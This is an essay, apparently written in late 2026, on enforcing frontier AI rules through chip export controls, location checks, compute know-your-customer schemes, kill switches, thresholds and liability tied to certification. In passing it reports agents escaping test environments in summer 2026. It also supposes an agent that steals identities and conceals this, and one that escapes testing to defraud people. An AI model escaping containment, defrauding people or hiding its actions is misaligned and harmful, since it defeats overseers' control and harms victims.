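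In Becker's terms, the penalty is already high and the chance of detection is probably low, so a few more officers in Southeast Asia might deter more smuggling than a longer maximum sentence. EconoTimes reports that Commerce will instead require licences for shipments of advanced chips to five more countries, with an exception tied to having a headquarters in the United States. The extra licences will produce more paperwork to check against deliveries, but BIS staff will still have to check it.

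### The Khan network

Export licensing has struggled before to stop a determined buyer. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. In December 1975 he left for Pakistan, taking centrifuge designs and the names of suppliers. In the following years he bought parts for Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme from European companies. Their governments required licences for nuclear exports, but many of the parts had other industrial uses and were not yet on control lists.

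Around 1987 Khan's associates began selling centrifuge technology to Iran, and they later supplied Libya and North Korea. *Nuclear Black Markets* (International Institute for Strategic Studies, 2007) gives the history of this trade. Khan bought under export licensing for almost 28 years, and his network supplied other countries for about 16 of those years.

Officials had known about him for much of that time. A Dutch court sentenced him in his absence to four years in prison in 1983 for trying to obtain secret information. Two years later an appeal court overturned the conviction because the authorities had not properly served him with a summons. Italy's privacy regulator had similar trouble notifying Clearview four decades later.

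The network fell because American and British intelligence agencies had sources inside it. In October 2003 they arranged for a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, to divert to an Italian port. Officials there removed containers of centrifuge parts, made in Malaysia and bound for Libya. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, received a pardon from Pakistan's president the next day and spent five years under house arrest.

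In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to control exports of materials related to weapons of mass destruction and to punish violations. Pakistan passed an export control law that year. Malaysia, where a factory had made parts for the network, did not pass a comprehensive one until 2010. While Khan was trading, the countries he traded through often had no law that their own police could use against him. Chip enforcement has the same weakness wherever a transit country has no reason to enforce an American export rule.

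Chip smugglers have a harder job than Khan did in one respect. A country with a working centrifuge design can learn to build more centrifuges, but a chip buyer who wants to stay near the frontier has to replace hardware every few years, and each purchase is another chance to catch the supplier. But intelligence agencies spent years penetrating Khan's network because they feared a nuclear weapon, and they may not give the same attention to a few hundred servers.

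### Checking where a chip is

If BIS can't send someone to count servers, the chips could report their own location. Brass and Aarne describe a way to do this in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets its reply within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A slow network can make the chip seem further away than it is, but never nearer. The method narrows the chip's location to an area, which is often enough to tell which country it is in but not which building. It works only if nobody can extract the key.

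Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on export-controlled chips. Nvidia has argued against building hidden controls into its products, saying that hackers might find them and customers might stop trusting the company. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China. But a location check does not need a remote off switch, and by December 2025 Nvidia had developed optional location software.

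Officials learn little about smugglers from an optional check, because smugglers can decline to use it. A compulsory check would be more useful, particularly if BIS treated a chip that stopped responding as a reason to visit. It would not cover most chips already in China, because their owners have no reason to install new software.

Location checks also cannot identify who is using a chip. A CBS News investigation found that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). A chip in a Texas data centre would pass every location check even if a developer in another country had rented it.

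### Checking who rents it

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of customers who rent very large amounts of computing power, much as banks must identify their customers. The companies would also report any of these customers who might be training a frontier model.

The Commerce Department proposed a rule like this in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and tell the department when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule.

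The FRONTIER Act would largely rely on developers to report themselves, so a customer check would help most with a developer who hides a training run. The provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it can see that 32,000 chips have run at full power for three months without reading the customer's data. It can cut off the customer within minutes, and it has assets and staff within regulators' reach, so a fine would be effective against it.

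But a cloud company might be tempted to be lenient with a customer who spends $100 million, as Binance was with its VIPs. Legislators could reduce that temptation by having outsiders audit the largest accounts and by making the provider liable for any check it knew was false. The rule would not cover foreign cloud companies unless their governments adopted it too. But many of these companies need American chips, so BIS could make customer checks a condition of an export licence.

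### Shutting down a data centre

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers switch off computing hardware. Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent MPs supported the amendment, *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (Sobel, 2026). Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes the aim as letting the government intervene when an AI system threatens lives, essential services or national security.

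The amendment would have allowed regulations letting a minister order the shutdown of a data centre or of AI systems running in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer networks, and that the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to explain the order to Parliament within seven days of making it.

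Data centres would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. Failing to do so would have been a crime. If officials believed that someone was committing this offence or was about to, the regulations could have let them close the premises and turn off the systems themselves. Operators could then have asked the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. These powers would have been much more direct than a daily fine, because officials would not have needed the operator's cooperation.

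But the amendment was poorly suited to developers that evade certification. It covered an AI system only if the system was available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services. It would not have covered a secret training run or an uncertified model that had not yet caused a failure.

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, took up the idea in the House of Lords and called it a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government rejected it in September 2026. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) reported the government's reason: blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, found the decision understandable. He thought a single country could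 not make such a switch work without help from AI providers and the wider infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

The government has a strong argument against using the power to keep a foreign model out of Britain. The argument is weaker when the system causing the damage is running in a British data centre, because turning off the machines would at least stop that copy. This would matter more often if more of the world's AI ran in Britain, but most large developers run theirs mainly in the United States.

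On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment, which would help it find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) says the new clause would give ministers broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Britain would still need leverage over a foreign company that refused to comply, as its long dispute with Clearview shows.

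California is considering a shutdown power that could reach more of the leading developers, since several have their headquarters there. A November report from its Government Operations Agency recommends that companies maintain verified ways to shut down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to turn that recommendation into law.

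### How efficiency erodes a compute threshold

Chip controls and customer checks both depend on dangerous models needing enough computation to be noticed. Most American frontier AI laws depend on this too, because they apply only above 10^26 operations.

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published figures that put this in doubt. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), citing Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), reported that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), says that many used considerably less and that the figure includes the later stages of training. One reply points out that the largest Claude models may still have used more.

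That possibility matters because the state laws and the FRONTIER Act cover only developers that have trained at least one model above the line. If Anthropic has trained just one, it remains a frontier developer and must meet the company-level duties, though it may not have to file the reports required for each new frontier model when it releases models below the line. A competitor that matched those smaller Claude models but never trained a model above the line would not be covered at all. The EU's line of 10^25 operations would cover more of these models.

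The problem grows as training methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. If that continues, the computation needed after *t* years to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today is

10^26 / 6^*t*

After two years the divisor is 36, which gives about 2.8 × 10^24 operations. The table uses the same H100 assumptions as before, with a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, and leaves out any improvement in the chips themselves.

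| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s for a 90-day run | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 | $139 million |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 5,400 | $23 million |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | $3.9 million |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 150 | $640,000 |

The same capability would fall below the EU's threshold in about 15 months. After one year, it would take roughly 5,300 chips. The $160 million of hardware in the Texas smuggling case would amount to about that many at $30,000 per chip. After two years, it would take 890 chips, which many ordinary businesses may rent, so a cloud company would find it harder to pick out a suspicious customer.

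The sixfold figure is uncertain, and progress could slow. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), an earlier study also led by Ho, found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. At that rate, performance that takes 10^26 operations, the American threshold, would take about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later, an eighth as many. The slower rate gives legislators more time, but a fixed threshold would still become outdated.

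If leading developers keep using more computation as methods improve, a computing threshold could still identify the most advanced models. But it would miss developers a few years behind, whose models might be just as dangerous as today's leading models. A risk such as help with a biological weapon depends on what a model can do, even if a better model exists.

backslashN called the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough. This seems right for agreements meant to last a decade. Monitoring can still buy time at the frontier, where developers find new dangers first.

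### Spending and capability thresholds

Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep pace, but a threshold of 2.8 × 10^24 operations would cover many more developers, most of them doing harmless work. The FRONTIER Act would also let officials raise its threshold but not lower it.

Another option is to regulate companies according to how much they spend on AI development, as the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers partly do. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for rules aimed at the developer rather than the individual model. A company that spends billions on research is likely to be near the frontier whatever mix of chips, data and staff it uses. Better algorithms don't take it below a spending threshold unless it cuts its budget, and accountants already know how to audit spending. Such a threshold would keep Anthropic covered even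 if none of its models exceeded 10^26 operations.

A spending threshold is bad at catching a small company that distils a larger rival's model, or someone who cheaply removes the safeguards from published weights. It also depends on financial accounts that a developer in hiding won't file.

A capability threshold addresses the danger directly. The law could require a certificate for any model that can, for example, find and exploit software flaws as well as a skilled expert. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies, and developers might not look very hard for abilities that would bring them under regulation.

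Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested one simple measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. He proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on it, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the data but argued against relying on loss alone, because it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A limit on loss would therefore encourage developers to put more effort into that stage. Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game.

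The three kinds of threshold work better in sequence. Officials could use computation or spending to decide who has to submit models for testing, then use the results to decide which models need a certificate. They would also need the power to call in a model that fell below the first threshold but looked dangerous, a power the European Commission already has under the AI Act.

California's SB 27, which State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026, would limit the share of a company's computing power that could go to AI research and set minimum spending on safety, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*. It might also limit how fast capabilities could advance. Mowshowitz supports the bill, though he says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier. A limit on a share doesn't become obsolete when training gets cheaper, because it rises and falls with the company's total.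 But to enforce the limit, inspectors would have to know what each cluster was doing, which is much harder than counting chips.

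## Making uncertified developers pay: liability tied to certification

A developer who stays below every computing threshold, or who trains on smuggled chips, may never deal with a regulator, but anyone the model harms can still sue. Several proposals use the threat of lawsuits to encourage certification, by making it harder to win damages from certified developers than from uncertified ones. This approach would not require the state to stop uncertified releases. The main difficulty is that the threat has less effect on developers with no money to lose.

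### Negligence and strict liability

An American who sues over harm from an AI model will usually have to prove negligence, which means proving that the developer's carelessness caused the harm. Under strict liability, they would only have to prove that the model caused it. Courts apply strict liability to activities that remain dangerous however careful people are, such as blasting with dynamite.

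Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wants developers of frontier AI to be strictly liable for the harm it causes. *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates the limits of negligence with a driver who hits someone with an SUV. A court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have done. In an AI case, Weil expects a court to ask only whether the developer used the usual safety techniques. A company could then release a model that nobody knows how to make safe and owe nothing, provided it took the same precautions as its competitors. Under strict liability, it would be liable despite those precautions, so it would have to consider whether to release the model at all.

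Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, adds that strict liability doesn't require legislators to agree on how dangerous AI is, because if the optimists are right, AI will cause little harm and developers will pay little.

SB 358, a narrower Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, would make a developer liable for an AI model's conduct if the same conduct by a human would be grounds for a lawsuit and neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to start a profitable online business, and the agent steals people's identities and hides what it has done. The user was not careless, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, but the developer could still be liable under the bill.

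Ordinary damages can't deter a developer from risking a catastrophe that would bankrupt it many times over. Weil proposes punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a much worse one was possible. Suppose a developer can pay at most $10 billion, and 1,000 of these near misses occur for every catastrophe. Courts could make developers account for a catastrophe costing up to $10 trillion by charging for part of the risk each time. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, the limit would be $100 billion. Nobody knows the ratio for AI, and courts would have to estimate the cost of a disaster that did not happen.

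A Lawfare essay argues for negligence liability because it directs attention to the people who build and manage AI systems. This is an advantage for certification, since a certifier could learn from a judgment that explained which decision was careless. A strict liability case might be resolved without identifying a careless decision.

### Scherer's two kinds of liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) proposes a new agency that would examine AI systems and certify the safe ones but could not ban the rest. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence, while anyone who developed, sold or operated an uncertified one would be strictly liable.

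Liability for uncertified systems would also be "joint and several", so a victim could recover the full amount from any company in the chain. That company could then sue the others for their share. A shop that sold an uncertified system made by a bankrupt start-up might have to pay for all of the harm, so it would have good reason to ask for a certificate first.

To get a certificate, a developer would have to hand over its source code and test results, and the agency would run its own tests. Developers could test an uncertified system without strict liability if they kept it in a closed environment, such as computers with no network connection. Agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, which shows why that condition matters.

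Scherer expected many disputes over whether the system that caused the harm was the certified version. A court would hold a hearing before trial to find when someone had altered the system beyond what the certificate covered. Companies involved before that point would face only negligence claims, and those involved afterwards would face strict liability. This would discourage people from modifying certified models carelessly. Finding that point would be harder now than in 2016 because developers update their models so often.

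The proposal relies on financial liability to discourage dangerous releases. Scherer acknowledged that if AI posed a catastrophic risk, it might be necessary to ban the sale of unapproved systems, as the United States does with medicines.

### Ball's shield against misuse claims

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify AI developers. A government commission would license several such bodies, and developers could choose whether to join one. The certifier would set safety standards and audit each developer once a year. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm caused by other people's misuse of its models.

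The idea of competing private regulators came partly from Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023). In their version, governments would require companies to buy the services of a private regulator. Ball made this voluntary, so a rogue actor could opt out without breaking any rule.

The shield would not cover a developer who was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It also would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as an agent that escaped during testing and defrauded people. But if a certified developer's ordinary negligence made misuse easier, it would owe the victims nothing. Under Scherer's plan, the victims could still sue.

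Ball defends the shield by comparing AI to electricity and the telephone. If a criminal uses a telephone to defraud people, the victims can't sue the telephone company. AI may become just as basic to the economy, and no company could pay for all the harm people do with it. The comparison is weaker for hosted models, because a developer can monitor requests and refuse some of them, which an electricity company can't do. It fits open weights better, since their developer can't see how people use them.

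### How SB 813 lost its shield

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a stronger version of Ball's plan. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, sponsored the bill, and Ball was a fellow there. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a certificate would have been a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. The defence would have covered both the developer of a certified model and the companies that used it.

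The committee described this defence as "near total immunity". It gave the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer. In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a victim could overcome with evidence.

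The bill stalled that year. Axios' *Bill spotlight* reported in October that Fathom planned to return with a different kind of legal protection and to promote similar bills in other states.

The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither the defence nor the presumption. The text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires a state agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations, but it does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit, an audit that followed the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

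That clause gives developers little that they didn't already have. Lawyers for consumers had told the Senate committee that companies could already use compliance with good safety standards to argue that they were careful. Following common practice isn't always enough to avoid liability, either. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat's owner for not having a working radio on board, although most tugboats didn't have one.

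Other states have given certificates different weight in court.

| State | Measure | Stage | Effect of a certificate in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Relevant evidence |
| Connecticut | HB 5222 | Enacted; pilot from October 2027 to March 2031 | Supporting evidence |
| Virginia | SB 384 and HB 797 | Signed April 2026 | None; the law only orders a study |
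| Ohio | HB 628 | Introduced in the 2025–26 session | Strong presumption against liability |
| Minnesota | SF 4636 | Introduced March 2026 | Presumption against liability |

The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets the dates of the state's pilot. According to Fathom, the state may approve up to five verifiers, and developers who pass will get "evidentiary support" in private lawsuits. Virginia's study was due by 1 November 2026. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, if the study recommended a framework for independent verification, it also had to consider whether licensing verifiers was feasible.

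Ohio's bill offers developers the most protection. To overcome the presumption in the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 628*, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual in civil cases, that the defendant had committed one of several listed kinds of misconduct and that this caused the injury. The list includes recklessness, misleading the verifier and failing to disclose a new risk, but not ordinary negligence, so a merely careless developer could keep its protection. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026) contains a similar presumption but doesn't specify what a victim must prove to overcome it.

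In both states, the protection would cover only risks that the verifier was licensed to check and had checked. A certificate for child safety would not protect a developer whose model had assisted a cyberattack.

### Strict liability with no reward for a certificate

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest AI models, published a bill for states to adopt. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable when their models cause a catastrophe. A catastrophe means at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The deaths, injuries or property damage could come from one event or accumulate over 12 months.

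The bill offers no defence or reduction in damages for certification, so a developer whose model had passed every available test would owe as much as one who had tested nothing. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) explains that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a laboratory they can't access. Adding a defence for certified developers, as Scherer proposed, would bring back that difficulty for those developers' victims.

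Developers would still have some reason to seek a certificate under the bill if the process helped them find dangerous flaws. But they could fix the same flaws without showing anyone their results.

The bill covers only developers that have done a training run above 10^26 operations. If a smaller company removed the safeguards from a frontier model, the original developer would be liable and the smaller company would be exempt. A developer that published a model's weights would be liable for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe they caused within five years of publication. Roman Storm's trial left it unclear when authors are responsible for what strangers do with published code, but this bill would settle the question for frontier models.

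### When a certificate is worth its price

Suppose a rich developer releases an uncertified model and faces a 0.5% chance each year of having to pay a $10 billion claim. Its expected cost is

0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million a year

If a certificate costs $20 million a year and removes all risk of liability, the developer saves $30 million a year by getting one.

None of these designs removes all liability. Scherer's still allows negligence claims, and Ball's still allows claims over the developer's own conduct. The $20 million certificate is still worth buying if it removes more than two-fifths of the expected cost. A certificate that is merely "relevant" in court, as in California, might not remove that much.

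Now suppose the developer is a shell company with $5 million in assets. As in Shavell's account of the judgment-proof problem, it can't lose more than it has, so its expected cost is at most

0.005 × $5 million = $25,000 a year

The certificate would cost the shell company 800 times as much as the lawsuits it prevents. At these odds, the certificate is worth buying only for a developer with at least $4 billion to lose. Anthropic has far more than that, but most start-ups have far less.

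Cheaper certificates would bring in some smaller developers, but probably not the shell company. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of model access to investigate OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney. The access for that one investigation cost 16 times the shell company's expected liability, not counting the investigators' pay.

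### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

A state could require every developer to carry insurance, so that victims would have someone to collect from. Scherer mentions this as a more market-based alternative to certification. The insurer would also have a reason to examine the model and charge more for a dangerous one.

If the law required $1 billion of cover, a fair premium at the same odds would be $5 million a year, which is everything the shell company has. A somewhat richer developer could afford the premium but wouldn't pay $20 million for a certificate to reduce it. To make the certificate worthwhile, the law would have to require more than $4 billion of cover, and insurers might refuse to sell that much for a technology with so little accident history. Weil points out that insurers and regulators would need better ways of estimating how much harm a model could do.

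The US nuclear industry has had a special liability system since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to Kierans and colleagues, the Act caps an operator's liability for a radiation accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry, so that victims can be paid quickly. They suggest that a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept certification.

Whether that works depends on who gets the cap. If every developer's liability stopped at $1 billion, the rich developer's expected cost would fall from $50 million to $5 million, and it would no longer buy the $20 million certificate. If only certified developers got the cap, a certificate would save it $45 million in expected claims, more than twice the price. But victims of a $10 billion accident would then be $9 billion short unless the government made up the difference.

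Weil thinks a cap on liability makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. A cap gives the developer no reason to prevent harm beyond the capped amount. In the nuclear industry, safety regulation can make up for this because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but Weil argues that nobody yet knows how to make frontier AI safe.

The nuclear precedent also depends on operators being unable to hide, since a reactor is a large, fixed building that its owner can't run without the authorities knowing. A developer willing to release a model without a certificate could release it without insurance too, so compulsory insurance needs the same enforcement as a licence. The insurance requirement would at least give prosecutors a simple offence to prove, and a cloud provider could ask for proof of cover before renting out its computers.

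### Directors, investors and hosts

If the company can't pay, the law could make the people behind it pay, as the Dutch privacy regulator considered doing with Clearview's directors. But if the shell company's director has $20 million, personal liability would add only $100,000 a year to the expected cost of operating without a certificate, still far too little to make the certificate worth its cost. Personal liability would matter more if the director were a billionaire, or if a court could also impose a prison sentence.

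The Future of Life Institute's bill could make some individuals liable, because it defines a developer to include anyone who controls the company through day-to-day authority over the development or release of its models. This could cover a founder who runs the laboratory. The bill exempts passive investors, lenders, and board members without that authority.

Under that exemption, a large company that manages a subsidiary's AI work would be liable for it, but an investment fund that pays for a risky release and leaves the management to others would lose only its investment. Making all investors liable would close this gap, but few people would buy shares in an AI company if they could lose their homes over its mistakes. A legislature could limit the liability to investors who own a large share of an uncertified developer and cap what each pays at a fixed multiple of their investment.

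Making hosts liable looks more promising. Suppose the shell company rents its computers from a cloud provider worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and the provider is jointly liable for uncertified models. The provider has the assets to pay that the shell company lacks, so it faces the full $50 million expected cost. It will either refuse the customer or charge at least $50 million extra, which makes the $20 million certificate the cheaper choice.

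Scherer's rule might have this effect, since it covers everyone involved in distributing or operating an uncertified system. A court would have to decide whether renting out computers counts. The Future of Life Institute's bill expressly exempts cloud hosts that don't help to shape the model. The exemption is fairer to a host that doesn't know what its customer is running, but it removes the best means of reaching a developer with no money.

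A website that hosts hundreds of thousands of free models could not examine each one, and strict liability might make it delete nearly all of them. The law could instead make hosts liable only for models above a capability or computing threshold, and only if they knew or could easily have found out that the model had no certificate.

### Certifiers competing to be lenient

When developers choose and pay their certifier, the certifier may attract customers by lowering its standards. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that SB 813 could start a "race to the bottom". It also noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, counted itself among the few organisations qualified to become a certifier. Fathom says it takes no corporate donations, which reduces concern about its independence but doesn't affect the pressure on other certifiers to lower their standards.

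Ball proposes that if a certifier ignored serious problems, the government commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose the liability shield. Careful developers would then avoid a lax certifier because they could lose their protection after another developer's accident.

This would work only if developers expected the commission to act. Suppose a lenient certifier saves a developer $15 million a year in safety work, and losing the shield would cost $50 million. The developer should choose the lenient certifier unless the chance of revocation is above 30% a year. A commission might rarely use this penalty, since it would expose several leading laboratories to lawsuits at once. Ball himself calls it a blunt instrument.

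Ohio's bill, like the original SB 813, could weaken the penalty further because it protects a developer whose model was certified when the injury happened. If an accident revealed that a certifier had been lax, the developer responsible for the accident could still use its certificate as a defense if the victims sued.

California's final law forbids fees that depend on the result of an assessment. This prevents the crudest form of bribery, but a developer that dislikes its result can still hire a different assessor next time. Developers can also give evaluators free access to their models. OpenAI gave METR $400,000 worth of access for its investigation. METR may have been entirely fair, but an evaluator that relies on such gifts has a reason not to offend the company. A public agency like Scherer's would not compete for customers, though it would have trouble hiring enough experts. Alternatively,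 the state could assign certifiers to developers and collect the fees itself.

### Victims who get nothing

The liability shield in Ball's plan would leave some victims able to sue only the person who misused the model, who may be poor or impossible to find. Ball replies that lawsuits compensate people badly anyway. He cites estimates that only about half the money awarded in American injury cases reaches the victims, compared with 85% under a federal programme for people injured by vaccines.

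Those figures are a good argument for a compensation fund, but the outline of Ball's plan doesn't include one. Under Scherer's plan, if every company behind a certified system were insolvent, a victim who had won a negligence case could claim the unpaid amount from a fund run by the agency.

The fund would not cover accidents caused by uncertified systems, whose developers are the least likely to be able to compensate victims. Covering these accidents would be fairer to victims, and a charge on all certified developers could finance it. Certified developers would object to paying for their rivals' accidents, but they would gain a reason to report uncertified competitors. The fund would not deter the shell company, which would lose the same $5 million whether or not the fund paid its victims.

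### Tracing the harm to a model

Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove that the developer was careless, but they still have to prove which model caused the harm. San Francisco's lawyers found that fake nudes carry no mark linking them to a particular website. The same may be true of malicious code or instructions for making a weapon.

The difficulty of tracing harm to the right model weakens the incentive to certify, even for rich developers. If victims could trace the harm only one time in four, the $50 million expected cost would fall to $12.5 million, less than the $20 million price of the certificate. The certificate is worth buying only if the chance of tracing the harm is above 40%.

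Weil accepts that lawsuits are a poor remedy for harm caused by a long chain of events. For example, if one laboratory publishes its methods and a rival then rushes out a dangerous model, the victims could not realistically sue the first laboratory. Weil suggests treaties under which countries would enforce each other's court judgments, to deal with foreign developers that have few local assets.

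Joint liability helps when victims know that several companies contributed to the harm but not how much each one contributed. Better records would help in more cases. A certificate could require developers to log how people use a hosted model, so that a court could check whether the model had produced a particular piece of code. An uncertified developer might protect itself by keeping no logs. The law could then presume that its model caused the harm if other evidence pointed that way, and leave the developer to prove otherwise. Victims could use that presumption only after identifying the developer.
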